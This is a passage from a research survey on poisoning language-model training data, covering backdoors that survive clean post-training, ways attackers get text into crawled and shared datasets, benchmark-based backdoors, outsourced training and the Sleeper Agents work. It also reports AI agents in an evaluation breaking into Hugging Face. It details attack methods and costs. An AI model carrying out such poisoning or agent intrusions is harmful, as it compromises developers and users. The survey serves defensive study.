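In the most complete test so far, from October 2026, Hu and colleagues poisoned the filtered web text used to train three models of the Qwen3 design, and followed the poison through to a working command-line agent. The poison was 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 short documents. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

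The later training stages used no poisoned data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them terminal commands and the rest general questions and safe answers. Preference tuning used 9,369 pairs of answers on safety topics. In reinforcement learning, the agents practised on 200 shell tasks that a program could check. Hu and colleagues tested for the payload after every stage. The figures below are Pass@32 for the largest model, which has 4 billion weights, averaged over three seeds.

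| Stage just completed | Company file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference tuning | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rate rises sharply during supervised fine-tuning on clean data. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model doesn't yet know the chat format used in the test. Fine-tuning teaches it that format, and the association it learned in pretraining then shows in its answers. A developer who tested the base model in the format of the finished product could find almost nothing and wrongly conclude that the model was clean. The rate also varied widely between base models. With the file path, the rates for the three seeds of the largest model ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining, but all three were above 80% after fine-tuning.

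Preference tuning hardly changed anything, in contrast to the result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. The payload is probably the reason, since Hu and colleagues' preference pairs dealt with harmful conversations and did not train the model to avoid an installation command. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the rate for the rare string but did not change it for the file path.

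The poisoned models were about as capable as the clean ones. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, against 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. After all the training stages, they started their answer with the right command on 67.2% of ordinary shell requests, against 64.6% for the clean model, and matched the reference answer exactly on 11.5%, against 11.9%. Judging by the exact-match scores, these agents are much weaker than commercial ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a stronger agent would treat a suspicious command it had learned in the same way.

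With less poison, the backdoor became much weaker. The run with 2,500 documents, which used the largest model, the rare string and a single seed, ended with the payload on 14 of 1,000 test prompts (1.4%). Each prompt was tried 32 times, and about 22 of the 32,000 attempts (0.07%) produced the payload. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger. Three prompts had produced the payload after preference tuning, and a run with 50,000 documents ended with only eight. More poison can't plausibly make a backdoor weaker, and Hu and colleagues attribute the odd order to noise. The 2,500-document run shows that a backdoor that small can outlast all the clean stages, but the rate is too uncertain to plan around.

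The fall also looks steeper than it probably is, because Hu and colleagues measured it from the most successful of their three seeds at the 0.1% poisoning rate. That run ended at 20.0%, and the least successful ended at 3.8%.

### Stated rules lasted better than examples

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some demonstrated the behaviour with a transcript in which an assistant meets the trigger and gives the command. The others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as though it were a fact about how a system works. The backdoor survived clean training much better when the documents stated the link. In the largest model, after all the clean stages, prompts containing the file path trigger produced the payload 92.7% of the time when the poison stated the link, and 3.2% of the time when it demonstrated the behaviour. With the rare string as the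 trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

They propose that a transcript teaches a habit of responding, which thousands of clean transcripts in fine-tuning then replace, while a stated rule teaches something closer to a belief, which clean examples of tool use do nothing to correct. This is plausible, but they tested only the models' behaviour, not their internals. The prose documents also varied more in style than the transcripts did, which could account for part of the gap.

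Backdoors planted through demonstrations don't always fade. Zhang and colleagues used transcripts throughout, and their gibberish and prompt-leaking backdoors survived. A model can learn either behavior as a simple pattern that is the same for every request. Such a pattern may be easier to carry into a new chat format than a command the model has to give as its answer to a particular task.

The longer-lasting poison is also harder for developers to spot. A filter can look for the speaker labels in a transcript, but a paragraph that mentions a configuration rule looks like much of the technical writing on the web.

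### Do larger models keep more of the poison, or less?

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, persistence grew with model size. Three months earlier, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) had found the reverse in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They mainly studied how planted web comments get into training data, but they also tested how such comments affect a model. For each of three pairs of competing companies, they wrote questions and answers that favoured one company over the other, and mixed them into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data.

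The score was the share of new comparisons in which the model considered the answer favouring the attacker's company more probable than the same answer with the names swapped. For the smallest model at 0.1% poison, it was 73.9% after pretraining, against 55.3% for a clean model, a shift of 18.6 points. After fine-tuning the two scores were 63.9% and 56.5%, a shift of 7.4 points. Dividing gives the persistence:

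$$R = \frac{63.9 - 56.5}{73.9 - 55.3} = \frac{7.4}{18.6} \approx 0.40$$

The same calculation gives 28% for the 150-million-weight model, 25% at 260 million, 4% at 709 million and 14% at 1.3 billion. The shift after pretraining was 19 to 21 points in all the models, so the larger ones had learned the preference as well as the smaller ones and then lost more of it.

| Study | Payload | Model size in weights | Clean stages | Effect of size on what remained |
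| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the prompt, with a trigger | 604 million to 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning | Larger models leaked more |
| Hu and colleagues | Remote command, with a trigger | 0.6 to 4 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | Rose from 13.1% to 92.7% of prompts with the file path |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preference, no trigger | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | Fell from 40% of the original shift to 4% and 14% |
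| Zhan and colleagues | Command that steals credentials, with a trigger | 3, 7 and 30 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | No steady trend: 7%, 20% and 8% |

The difference in measures does not explain the conflict. Pass@32 inflates Hu and colleagues' figures, but Pass@1 also rose with model size, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%. Lower exposure to poison also does not explain why Graf and colleagues' larger models lost their preference. The team trained every model on 40 tokens of text per weight, so the largest saw twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

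The trigger offers a better explanation. If larger models learn faster from poisoned examples, they probably learn faster from clean ones too. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, and a brand preference without a trigger is part of those answers, so a model that learns quickly could also lose the preference quickly. The clean data in Hu and colleagues' pipeline contained nothing that resembled the trigger, so training on it did little to weaken the planted rule, however quickly the larger model learned. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation only in part. The beliefs they planted without a trigger survived supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning in models of up to 7 billion weights, and they saw no clear pattern with size.

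The form of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues' documents were demonstrations, questions with slanted answers, and Hu and colleagues' demonstrations mostly failed to last. Ordinary-looking text alone doesn't make poison durable, since plain questions and answers without speaker labels left almost no trace after fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' two largest models. But form can't explain the opposite trends by itself, because even demonstrations lasted better in the largest of Hu and colleagues' models, where the rate with the file path was 3.2%, compared with 0.0% in the smallest.

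Graf and colleagues also changed the test format between the two measurements, questioning each base model in the format of its own poison and each fine-tuned model in the chat format. Part of the drop may have occurred because the preference didn't carry over from one format to the other, which would make their persistence figures too low. Hu and colleagues used the chat format throughout, so their base models scored too low and any persistence fraction calculated from those scores would exceed 1. The two sets of results therefore can't be compared directly.

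The evidence on the other side is also thin. Graf and colleagues used 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, so the 2.6 points that remained in their largest model are only one or two answers in sixty. Persistence rose between their models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, but by too little to mean much. The model sizes in the two studies barely overlap. Hu and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, also kept little of its backdoor, and the steep rise they found came at 1.7 and 4 billion, above the size of Graf and colleagues' largest model. Zhan and colleagues tested larger models and found no trend in either direction, but their largest came from a different model family and uses only about a tenth of its weights for any one token.

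Putting triggered and untriggered payloads through the same training recipe at every model size would settle much of this. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a larger model will keep at least as much of a triggered backdoor as a smaller one. Graf and colleagues' result gives some reason for optimism about mild, untriggered bias, but it doesn't show that size protects a model from a planted command.

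### Longer clean training in practice

Commercial developers do far more clean post-training than these experiments included. The Olmo team trained its smaller reasoning model on about sixteen times as many supervised examples as Hu and colleagues used, twenty times as many preference prompts and five hundred times as many reinforcement-learning problems. That much clean data could remove more of a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned backdoors faded almost completely after 100,000 clean samples. But when Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning one of their agents on the same clean data past the planned end, the success rate fell further without reaching zero.

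None of these experiments included the extra training stage on selected text that the Olmo team added between pretraining and fine-tuning. That stage alone used as much text as Hu and colleagues' entire pretraining. Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how such a stage affects poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers test whether backdoors survive by planting harmless ones in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and measuring what remains at the end of the pipeline. The Gaperon team planted its language-switching triggers in only one quantity. A developer who planted several quantities and tested after every stage would learn how much poisoning their clean training can undo.

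## How poisoned samples get into community datasets and crawled text

The experiments described so far began with the poison already in the training data, but an outside attacker has to get it there first. Her two main options are to put text on the web where a crawler may collect it, or to publish or add to a dataset that other people download for training. Software selects the crawled text, and the attacker can't easily tell which of her pages it kept. People choose which datasets to use, so a poisoned dataset has to offer something they want.

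### Links whose content changes

Hundreds of earlier studies assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and examined what the attacker could do as a result. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could actually alter one. It starts with datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with a caption for each, and developers have to download the images from the original websites. Publishers distribute links because storing the images would cost too much, or because of copyright and privacy concerns.

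The publisher's software processes each image when it builds the list of web addresses, but the developer downloads whatever those addresses return months or years later. The images can differ because a website's owner only rents its domain name. If the owner stops renewing it, anyone can buy the name and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

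In 2022, expired domains hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in ten image datasets, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. By buying the cheapest of these domains, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. New datasets were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year the publisher spent collecting the links.

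This attacker controls the pictures but not the captions, so she must find addresses whose captions suit her purpose. To test whether this is enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. In 60% of trials, the model put a chosen picture in the wrong category. In a second test, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Neither attack was a backdoor, because each affected only one chosen picture and had no trigger.

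They also checked whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains from each one, recorded the requests and answered each with "not found". A download counted only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the files they controlled for that dataset, and those files made up at least half of that address's requests. More than 800 downloads met this strict test in six months, and an attacker who owned the same domains could have poisoned every one of them.

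Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six followed their recommendation to distribute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A developer can compute the hash of each downloaded file and discard any that don't match. The researchers also supplied a patch for the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

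Some of the reluctance to check hashes may come from how much harmless data the checks would discard. A picture's hash changes even when a website only resizes or recompresses the picture. When the researchers compared LAION-400M as first released with a copy they downloaded five months later, about 175 million images had changed noticeably. A strict hash check would have discarded at least 43% of the dataset, and as far as the researchers could tell, nearly all of those images had changed for harmless reasons.

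Language models are less exposed to split-view poisoning than image models, since Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits. Developers who download the same crawl get the same text, even if the websites have since changed. An attacker could still buy an expired domain to get text into the next crawl.

### Snapshots on a timetable

Wikipedia forbids dataset builders from crawling its live site and instead publishes complete copies at regular intervals. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a copy. But the copying follows a public schedule and goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and make a bad edit shortly before then. Editors then repair the live article, but the copy keeps the bad edit permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

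The risk depends on how accurately an attacker can predict when an article will be copied and how quickly editors undo bad edits. From records of past snapshots and edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned about 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Because English Wikipedia has several million articles, this would take hundreds of thousands of malicious edits in about a day, which editors would surely notice. A few hundred edits would be much easier to miss, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' base models. But those documents were long passages written by the attacker, and a Wikipedia edit of that length would be conspicuous.

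"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests that Wikipedia either copy articles in random order for its snapshots or hold new edits back until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

Wikipedia also makes up a much smaller part of training data than it used to. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection of training text. In the corpus behind Olmo 3, it accounts for only 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues. They therefore looked at the rest of the web, where an attacker doesn't know in advance which pages a developer will use.

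### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments under articles on websites she doesn't own. They call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the chance that such a comment ends up in a finished training corpus by multiplying three probabilities. The page must accept outside content, the comment must still be there after software has turned the page into plain text, and the page must pass the developer's filters:

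$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{injectable}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{captured}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{not filtered}} \approx 0.0013$$

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage. To estimate the first, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive for comment sections and found them on 3.4%. To estimate the other two, they replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with short poisoned questions and answers, then ran the pages through the tools that the Olmo team used. The table shows how many of a million randomly chosen pages would pass each stage.

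| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages the attacker tries | | 1,000,000 |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes the rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language checks | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

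An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus needs about n/p attempts, where p is the chance of inclusion. For 250 documents, that comes to

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

The paper's introduction gives the chance as 0.15%, which would lower the number of pages to about 167,000. The attacker can skip most of them, because 96.6% have no comment section, and would post only about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues put the plausible range at 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible for someone who automates the posting.

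The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker in one respect, because it counts every page with a recognisable comment section, including those where visitors need an account to comment. In a separate count from the same archive, only 84,000 of 373,000 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. An attacker who could use only these pages would have to try about 820,000. Moderators and spam filters would also remove some of her comments, and a simulation on saved pages can't measure how many.

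The 250-document target may also be too low. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments contain only 12,500 tokens of poison, a thirty-fourth of the amount in that experiment. If the total amount of text matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final corpus, which would take attempts on more than 6 million pages. Nobody has tested whether the amount of text or the number of documents matters for documents this short. Hu and colleagues failed to plant a command with 250 documents of about 200 tokens, which suggests that an attacker shouldn't count on 250 comments.

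The wording of a poisoned comment made little difference to whether it got through the filters. Pages with poisoned comments passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for similar pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate. The filters score each page as a whole, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it.

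The 0.13% of Common Crawl that attackers could reach through comment sections is larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Olmo 3's documents. However, a single attacker would have to comment on practically every page that has a comment section to reach that much of the crawl, so 0.13% is the share that is exposed, not the share one attacker could poison. Smaller targets may be easier, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the corpus in languages with little text online.

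### Why advertisements did not work

Poisoned text placed through advertising networks may not reach crawled datasets, even though these networks place other people's content on an enormous number of websites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. In 92.9% of the slots, they found only an empty placeholder, which a visitor's browser fills by running scripts after the page loads. Common Crawl saves pages without running those scripts.

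Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with a tool that behaves like a full browser. Most of the slots now held an advertisement, but in 75.9% of them it sat in a separate frame, which the browser isolates from the rest of the page for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray pieces of code, and none came from an advertiser.

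This result covers only automated advertising. Sponsored articles and advertisements that a website inserts itself can appear as ordinary text on the page, and Graf and colleagues left them out because the site's owner chooses or approves them.

### From one upload to many datasets

Anyone with an account can publish on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets. Another user might merge several of these datasets, remove duplicates and publish the result under a new name. Someone else might translate it or have a language model rewrite the answers in a better style. A developer may then add that version to a mix many times larger without having heard of the person who wrote the original samples.

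Carlini and colleagues noticed that people rarely downloaded LAION's largest lists of crawled data, which have billions of entries, in full. They downloaded smaller datasets drawn from those lists instead, such as LAION-Aesthetics. An attacker who poisoned a large list would also reach users of the smaller datasets.

If an uploader hides 100 poisoned samples in a dataset of 10,000, and a developer later merges it into a collection of 1 million, the poisoning rate drops from 1% to 0.01%. The number of poisoned samples, which mattered far more in the fine-tuning experiments, is still 100. Random sampling lowers that number, so a developer who keeps a random tenth of the uploaded dataset would keep about ten poisoned samples. Translation can raise it. A user who adds versions in five other languages could turn 100 poisoned samples into 600, and a program that removes duplicates would probably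 not detect the translations as copies.

Rewriting removes some kinds of poison and preserves others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rephrase poisoned pages in the style of an encyclopaedia. Samples meant to plant gibberish survived in 1.2% of the pages and samples meant to make a model repeat its prompt in 1.0%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. When the poison combined a harmful answer with a trigger string, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%. Most of those pages would therefore still expose a model to harmful text without teaching it the backdoor.

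Wu and colleagues found much the same when three commercial models rewrote poisoned exam questions. Triggers made of rare words disappeared from every question, but a trigger based on the topic of AI remained in more than 99.5% of them, and one based on the layout of the answer options remained in all of them. A model asked to paraphrase keeps the subject and format and drops whatever looks like a mistake. After training on the rewritten questions, the surviving triggers produced the payload more than 99% of the time. Rewriting outside data therefore gives useful protection against odd strings, but almost none against the ordinary-text triggers described earlier.

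An attacker can also poison recordings of agents. Developers build training data by letting a capable agent carry out tasks on live websites and saving each step. If one of these sites contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them, the recording shows the agent doing what the attacker wanted. The prompt injection would otherwise affect only that task, but if developers train on the recording, it becomes a poisoned sample.

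### Who checks a dataset, and what the checks establish

Hugging Face publishes datasets without editorial approval. Its automatic scans look for malicious files, so they would miss a poisoned answer written in plain prose. Whoever merges the dataset into a larger one is the next person with a reason to inspect it, but will mostly check formatting, duplicates and quality. The developer who trains a model on the merged data relies mostly on automatic checks like the Olmo team's, and everyone involved can reasonably assume that someone else looked more closely.

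A dataset card is the description that accompanies an upload. It usually covers where the data came from, how the uploader processed it and what licence applies. The uploader writes the card, so it is useful only if she is honest. Even an honest card can be incomplete, because someone who merges ten datasets may know only what she read on their cards.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes tools that save the exact state of a dataset, so that a training run can refer to that state even as the publisher changes the data. Pinning a dataset version in this way protects a developer if someone later takes over the publisher's account and adds poison, but not if the poison was already there. The developer will also miss any later clean-up unless she moves to the newer version.

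Hashes have a similar limit. A matching hash shows only that the developer's file is identical to the one the publisher hashed, so a file that was poisoned before the publisher hashed it will still match. Editing the data, such as by translating it or merging it with another dataset, also produces a new hash that nobody can check against the original hashes.

Tracing a sample back to its author would require a record of every step. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the existing standards for such records, developed for ordinary software, can't represent how AI systems are built. A dataset or model often has many parents, several organisations contribute to it, and repeating a step such as training does not give the same result. A dataset's history is also only as complete as the notes people kept when they first collected the data. If a supplier changes how it cleans its text without announcing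 it, the change reaches everyone downstream without a new version number.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a list of 5 billion images. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion and many derived image generators on LAION-5B, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list them all. Although this case involved no attacker, a platform that discovered a poisoned dataset would have the same difficulty. It could delete the upload, but it could not find every merged copy or every model trained on one.

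### Benchmark authors as suppliers

A poisoned dataset only works if developers choose to use it. Wu and colleagues studied one reason they might, which is that companies compare their models by benchmark scores and want data that raises them. In an attack they call BenchDoor, the attacker publishes either a benchmark of their own or a training set that improves results on someone else's benchmark, and the same data plants a backdoor.

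They tested this on two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 4 billion, using three tasks. The models answered exam questions (5% poisoning rate), classified tweets as positive or negative (10%), and took a test of how often they wrongly refuse harmless requests (2%). In the third task, the backdoor triggered a refusal whenever someone asked a harmless question about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use, so it would harm people looking for help.

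In the simplest case, the attacker supplies only training data and the benchmark is clean. After training on the poisoned data, the models scored between 2 and 37 points higher than before, and they produced the payload on 92% to 100% of new inputs containing the trigger. Gains were smallest on the exam questions, where Qwen's score rose from 61.3% to 63.6%.

In other versions, the attacker poisons the benchmark's test questions. The developer then trains on those questions, on new ones that a language model writes from them, or on the new ones left after filtering out those too similar to the originals. Even with this filtering, a common precaution against inflated scores, scores rose by 17 to 42 points and the payload appeared at least 90% of the time. On the exam and tweet tasks, some questions in the poisoned benchmark had the attacker's answer as the official answer, so a model earned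 points for learning the backdoor.

On the exam and tweet tasks, Wu and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Training on relevant examples usually raises a score, so when the benchmark is clean, the gains show that a dataset can be useful and poisoned at once, but not that the poison improves it. They ran each of the 30 combinations only once, on models far smaller than those of large developers. When they put the poison into preference data instead, scores rose again but the payload appeared at most 30% of the time, which fits the earlier finding that preference data is harder to poison.

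The researchers did not test whether a developer would adopt such data. A company may consider who published it, what it costs and whether its own rules allow it. Developers may not adopt an unknown uploader's dataset even if it improves scores by two points, while the creator of a respected benchmark already has the trust this attack requires.

### Attempts and incidents outside the laboratory

No developer trained a model on poisoned data from any of these studies. Carlini and colleagues did not serve altered images from the domains they bought, Graf and colleagues worked on saved pages, and Wu and colleagues are keeping their poisoned datasets private. Real attempts to spoil training data exist, but most of their organisers want to damage models in general rather than plant a hidden trigger.

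Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, offers website owners links to a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The owners hide the links in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will follow them. The organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the organisers work for major American AI companies.

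Nobody has shown that the project affected a model. Landymore points out that developers may find the material easy to remove, and because the project is public, they can study what it distributes. General sabotage is probably also harder than planting a backdoor. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data, but tiny amounts of targeted poison can teach them a specific mistake. Buggy code that makes a model worse at programming would lower its scores on ordinary coding tests, so a developer could notice.

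A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, created in January 2026, reached 46,000 followers within about eight months. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) credits such groups with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat an invented report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This is poor evidence of training-data poisoning, because a search summary draws on pages the search engine has just found. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) treats the trend as both a protest and a security concern, and warns of collateral damage.

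The best-documented incident with a malicious dataset was a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when intruders uploaded a dataset that made the platform's computers run their code. The newsletter article *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach* describes how they exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation, and the evaluation group METR investigated in August. The dataset caused the damage when the platform opened it, before anyone could have trained on it. An intruder with that much access might also be able to alter other people's published datasets, though a developer who had saved a hash of the original could detect the change.

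In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published research on data aimed at coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's program runs on the victim's computer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so only the dataset route is partial data poisoning. Microsoft's summary describes what such attacks can do but does not identify a victim.

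None of these cases is a confirmed example of an outsider using public data to plant a backdoor in a model that people use. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked for a related attack by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. In the first dataset, the only match was a domain whose new owner showed an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, 4.1 million of 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed picture, too many to inspect, so they examined a sample of a few thousand and found nothing malicious.

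That search could find only attacks in which a domain changed hands. It would have missed a planted comment, a poisoned page the attacker had owned from the start, or a dishonest upload to a dataset platform. A backdoor would also be hard to trace from the finished model back to its source. Users who never encounter the trigger have nothing to report, and a user who does encounter it sees one strange answer with no sign of which sample caused it.

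## Outsourced training, outsourced data work and full control compared

The attackers in the previous section were strangers to the developers who might use their text. Companies also pay suppliers to do part of the work on a model, and a dishonest supplier can do more than a stranger. How much more depends on which part of the work the company outsources.

### Two meanings of outsourcing

Researchers who study backdoors write about outsourcing in two senses. In outsourced training, a company hands over the training run. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who sends a trainer a network design and gets the weights back. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so it tests the network on data the trainer has never seen and accepts it only if the accuracy reaches a target. Until then, the trainer can do whatever she likes, including adding samples, changing the learning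 rate or batch size, and setting the weights by hand.

In outsourced data work, the company hands over only the collection or labelling of the data. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a victim who has too little data of its own, so it uses other people's datasets or pays outsiders to do all of its annotation, then fine-tunes the model itself. A dishonest supplier has only partial control in this arrangement, whereas outsourced training gives her full pipeline control.

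Attacks by a hired trainer and attacks through the data alone are easy to confuse because both can use poisoned samples. The trainer in *BadNets* could also edit the weights, but Gu and colleagues mostly used poisoned samples. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Later researchers used the same method without assuming that the attacker controls training. Zhao and colleagues, for example, use "BadNets" as the name of an attack that poisons 2% of a fine-tuning set. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also blurs the distinction by listing training-time poisoning as an attack that needs access to training. A hired trainer has that access, but someone who poisons a web page doesn't need it.

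Gu and colleagues gave their attacker so much power because they expected many users to pay someone else to train deep networks, which took weeks of computing. Earlier researchers had usually let the attacker influence a fixed share of the data, which Gu and colleagues thought sensible for models that take little computing to train.

### One company, four suppliers

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers its customers' questions. It could buy help in four ways.

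A company could pay an agency to answer 10,000 questions that customers have already asked. The agency writes only the answers, so it can't add a rare string to the questions as a trigger. To plant a backdoor, it would have to use a trigger that customers already supply, such as a topic or an angry tone. The company still has every sample, the base model and the training program. It could pay a second agency to answer some of the same questions and compare the results. But two honest agencies will also word an answer differently, so a slightly slanted answer is harder to notice than a wrong label on a picture.

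A company could download a dataset of questions and answers. The publisher wrote both the question and the answer in each sample and chose which samples to poison, so she can use any trigger. The company can still read and filter the data. Because it runs the training, it can also train one model with the dataset and one without it, and compare their behavior.

A company could upload its samples to a fine-tuning service. It still has its own copy of the samples, but cannot use them to check what the provider trained on. Some providers return the weights, which the company can compare with those of the base model it asked for. Others keep the weights and only let the company send requests to the model, so it can judge the model only by its outputs. OpenAI does this with the service Souly and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Renting computers is a milder form of outsourcing. Gu and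 colleagues give Amazon's rented machines as an example, but a customer who rents a machine runs its own training program, so the owner would have to tamper with a job the customer controls.

Finally, the company could buy or download a finished model. The seller, or someone before them, chose the pretraining data, the loss, the settings and the files that come with the weights. Guo and colleagues point out that the company can then act only after training. It can test the model on clean data, watch its inputs and outputs and, if it has the weights, look inside. A defender can check the training data only under partial control, where an honest trainer holds it.

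Training the purchased model further does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier of American traffic signs and then retrained it, as a buyer might, to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained classifier was 25% less accurate on average on images with the trigger.

### What control of the training run adds

The clearest difference is in the loss. Dividing the sum that training minimises under partial data poisoning by the benign share, 1 − α, gives

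$$\bar{L}_b(\theta) + w\,\bar{L}_p(\theta), \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

An attacker who just supplies data can raise w only by adding more poison. If 250 poisoned documents ended up among the 3.87 billion in Olmo 3's pretraining text, w would be about 0.000000065, counted by documents. A hired trainer can set w to 1, which gives the same 250 documents about 15 million times as much weight. The equal-weight formula in some papers is a fair description of the trainer's influence, but it overstates the influence of someone who only supplies data.

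She can also add terms to the loss that no training text could express, such as a penalty for any change in how the model answers ordinary requests. Guo and colleagues mention attackers who design a loss to make a backdoor easier to plant. According to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), two of the agent backdoors described earlier, by Pallakonda and colleagues and in *Kerkoporta*, come from a mix of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that hides the payload behind normal behaviour. An attacker who only supplies samples can't choose what the reinforcement learning rewards.

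An attacker who runs the training also controls its settings and the order of samples. She can choose a high learning rate, which reduces the number of poisoned samples she needs, place those samples where they work best in the order, and stop training once the backdoor is reliable.

A hired trainer's most useful advantage may be that she can test the backdoor. In Pallakonda and colleagues' agents, the random seed alone greatly changed how well the backdoor worked, so a hired trainer could train several models and deliver the one whose backdoor works best. Someone who poisons a web page gets whatever the developer's single run produces, and may never find out whether the backdoor worked.

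The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments show what an attacker with this much control can plant. Researchers led by Anthropic fine-tuned language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote working code but added security flaws when its prompt gave a certain year, according to *AI sleeper agents*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues poisoned didn't learn a very similar backdoor. The models and amounts of data differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the idea that a difficult payload is easier to plant for someone who runs the training. The *Sleeper Agents* backdoors also survived safety training, which the team wanted to test, but the study provides no evidence that an outsider could plant one.

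### Changing a model after training

An attacker with access to a finished model can edit its weights directly instead of training it. In 2021, Guo and colleagues excluded direct weight editing from their survey because they considered it inflexible and of limited interest. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed that such a method, which they call Lazarus, can plant a command in a modern agent.

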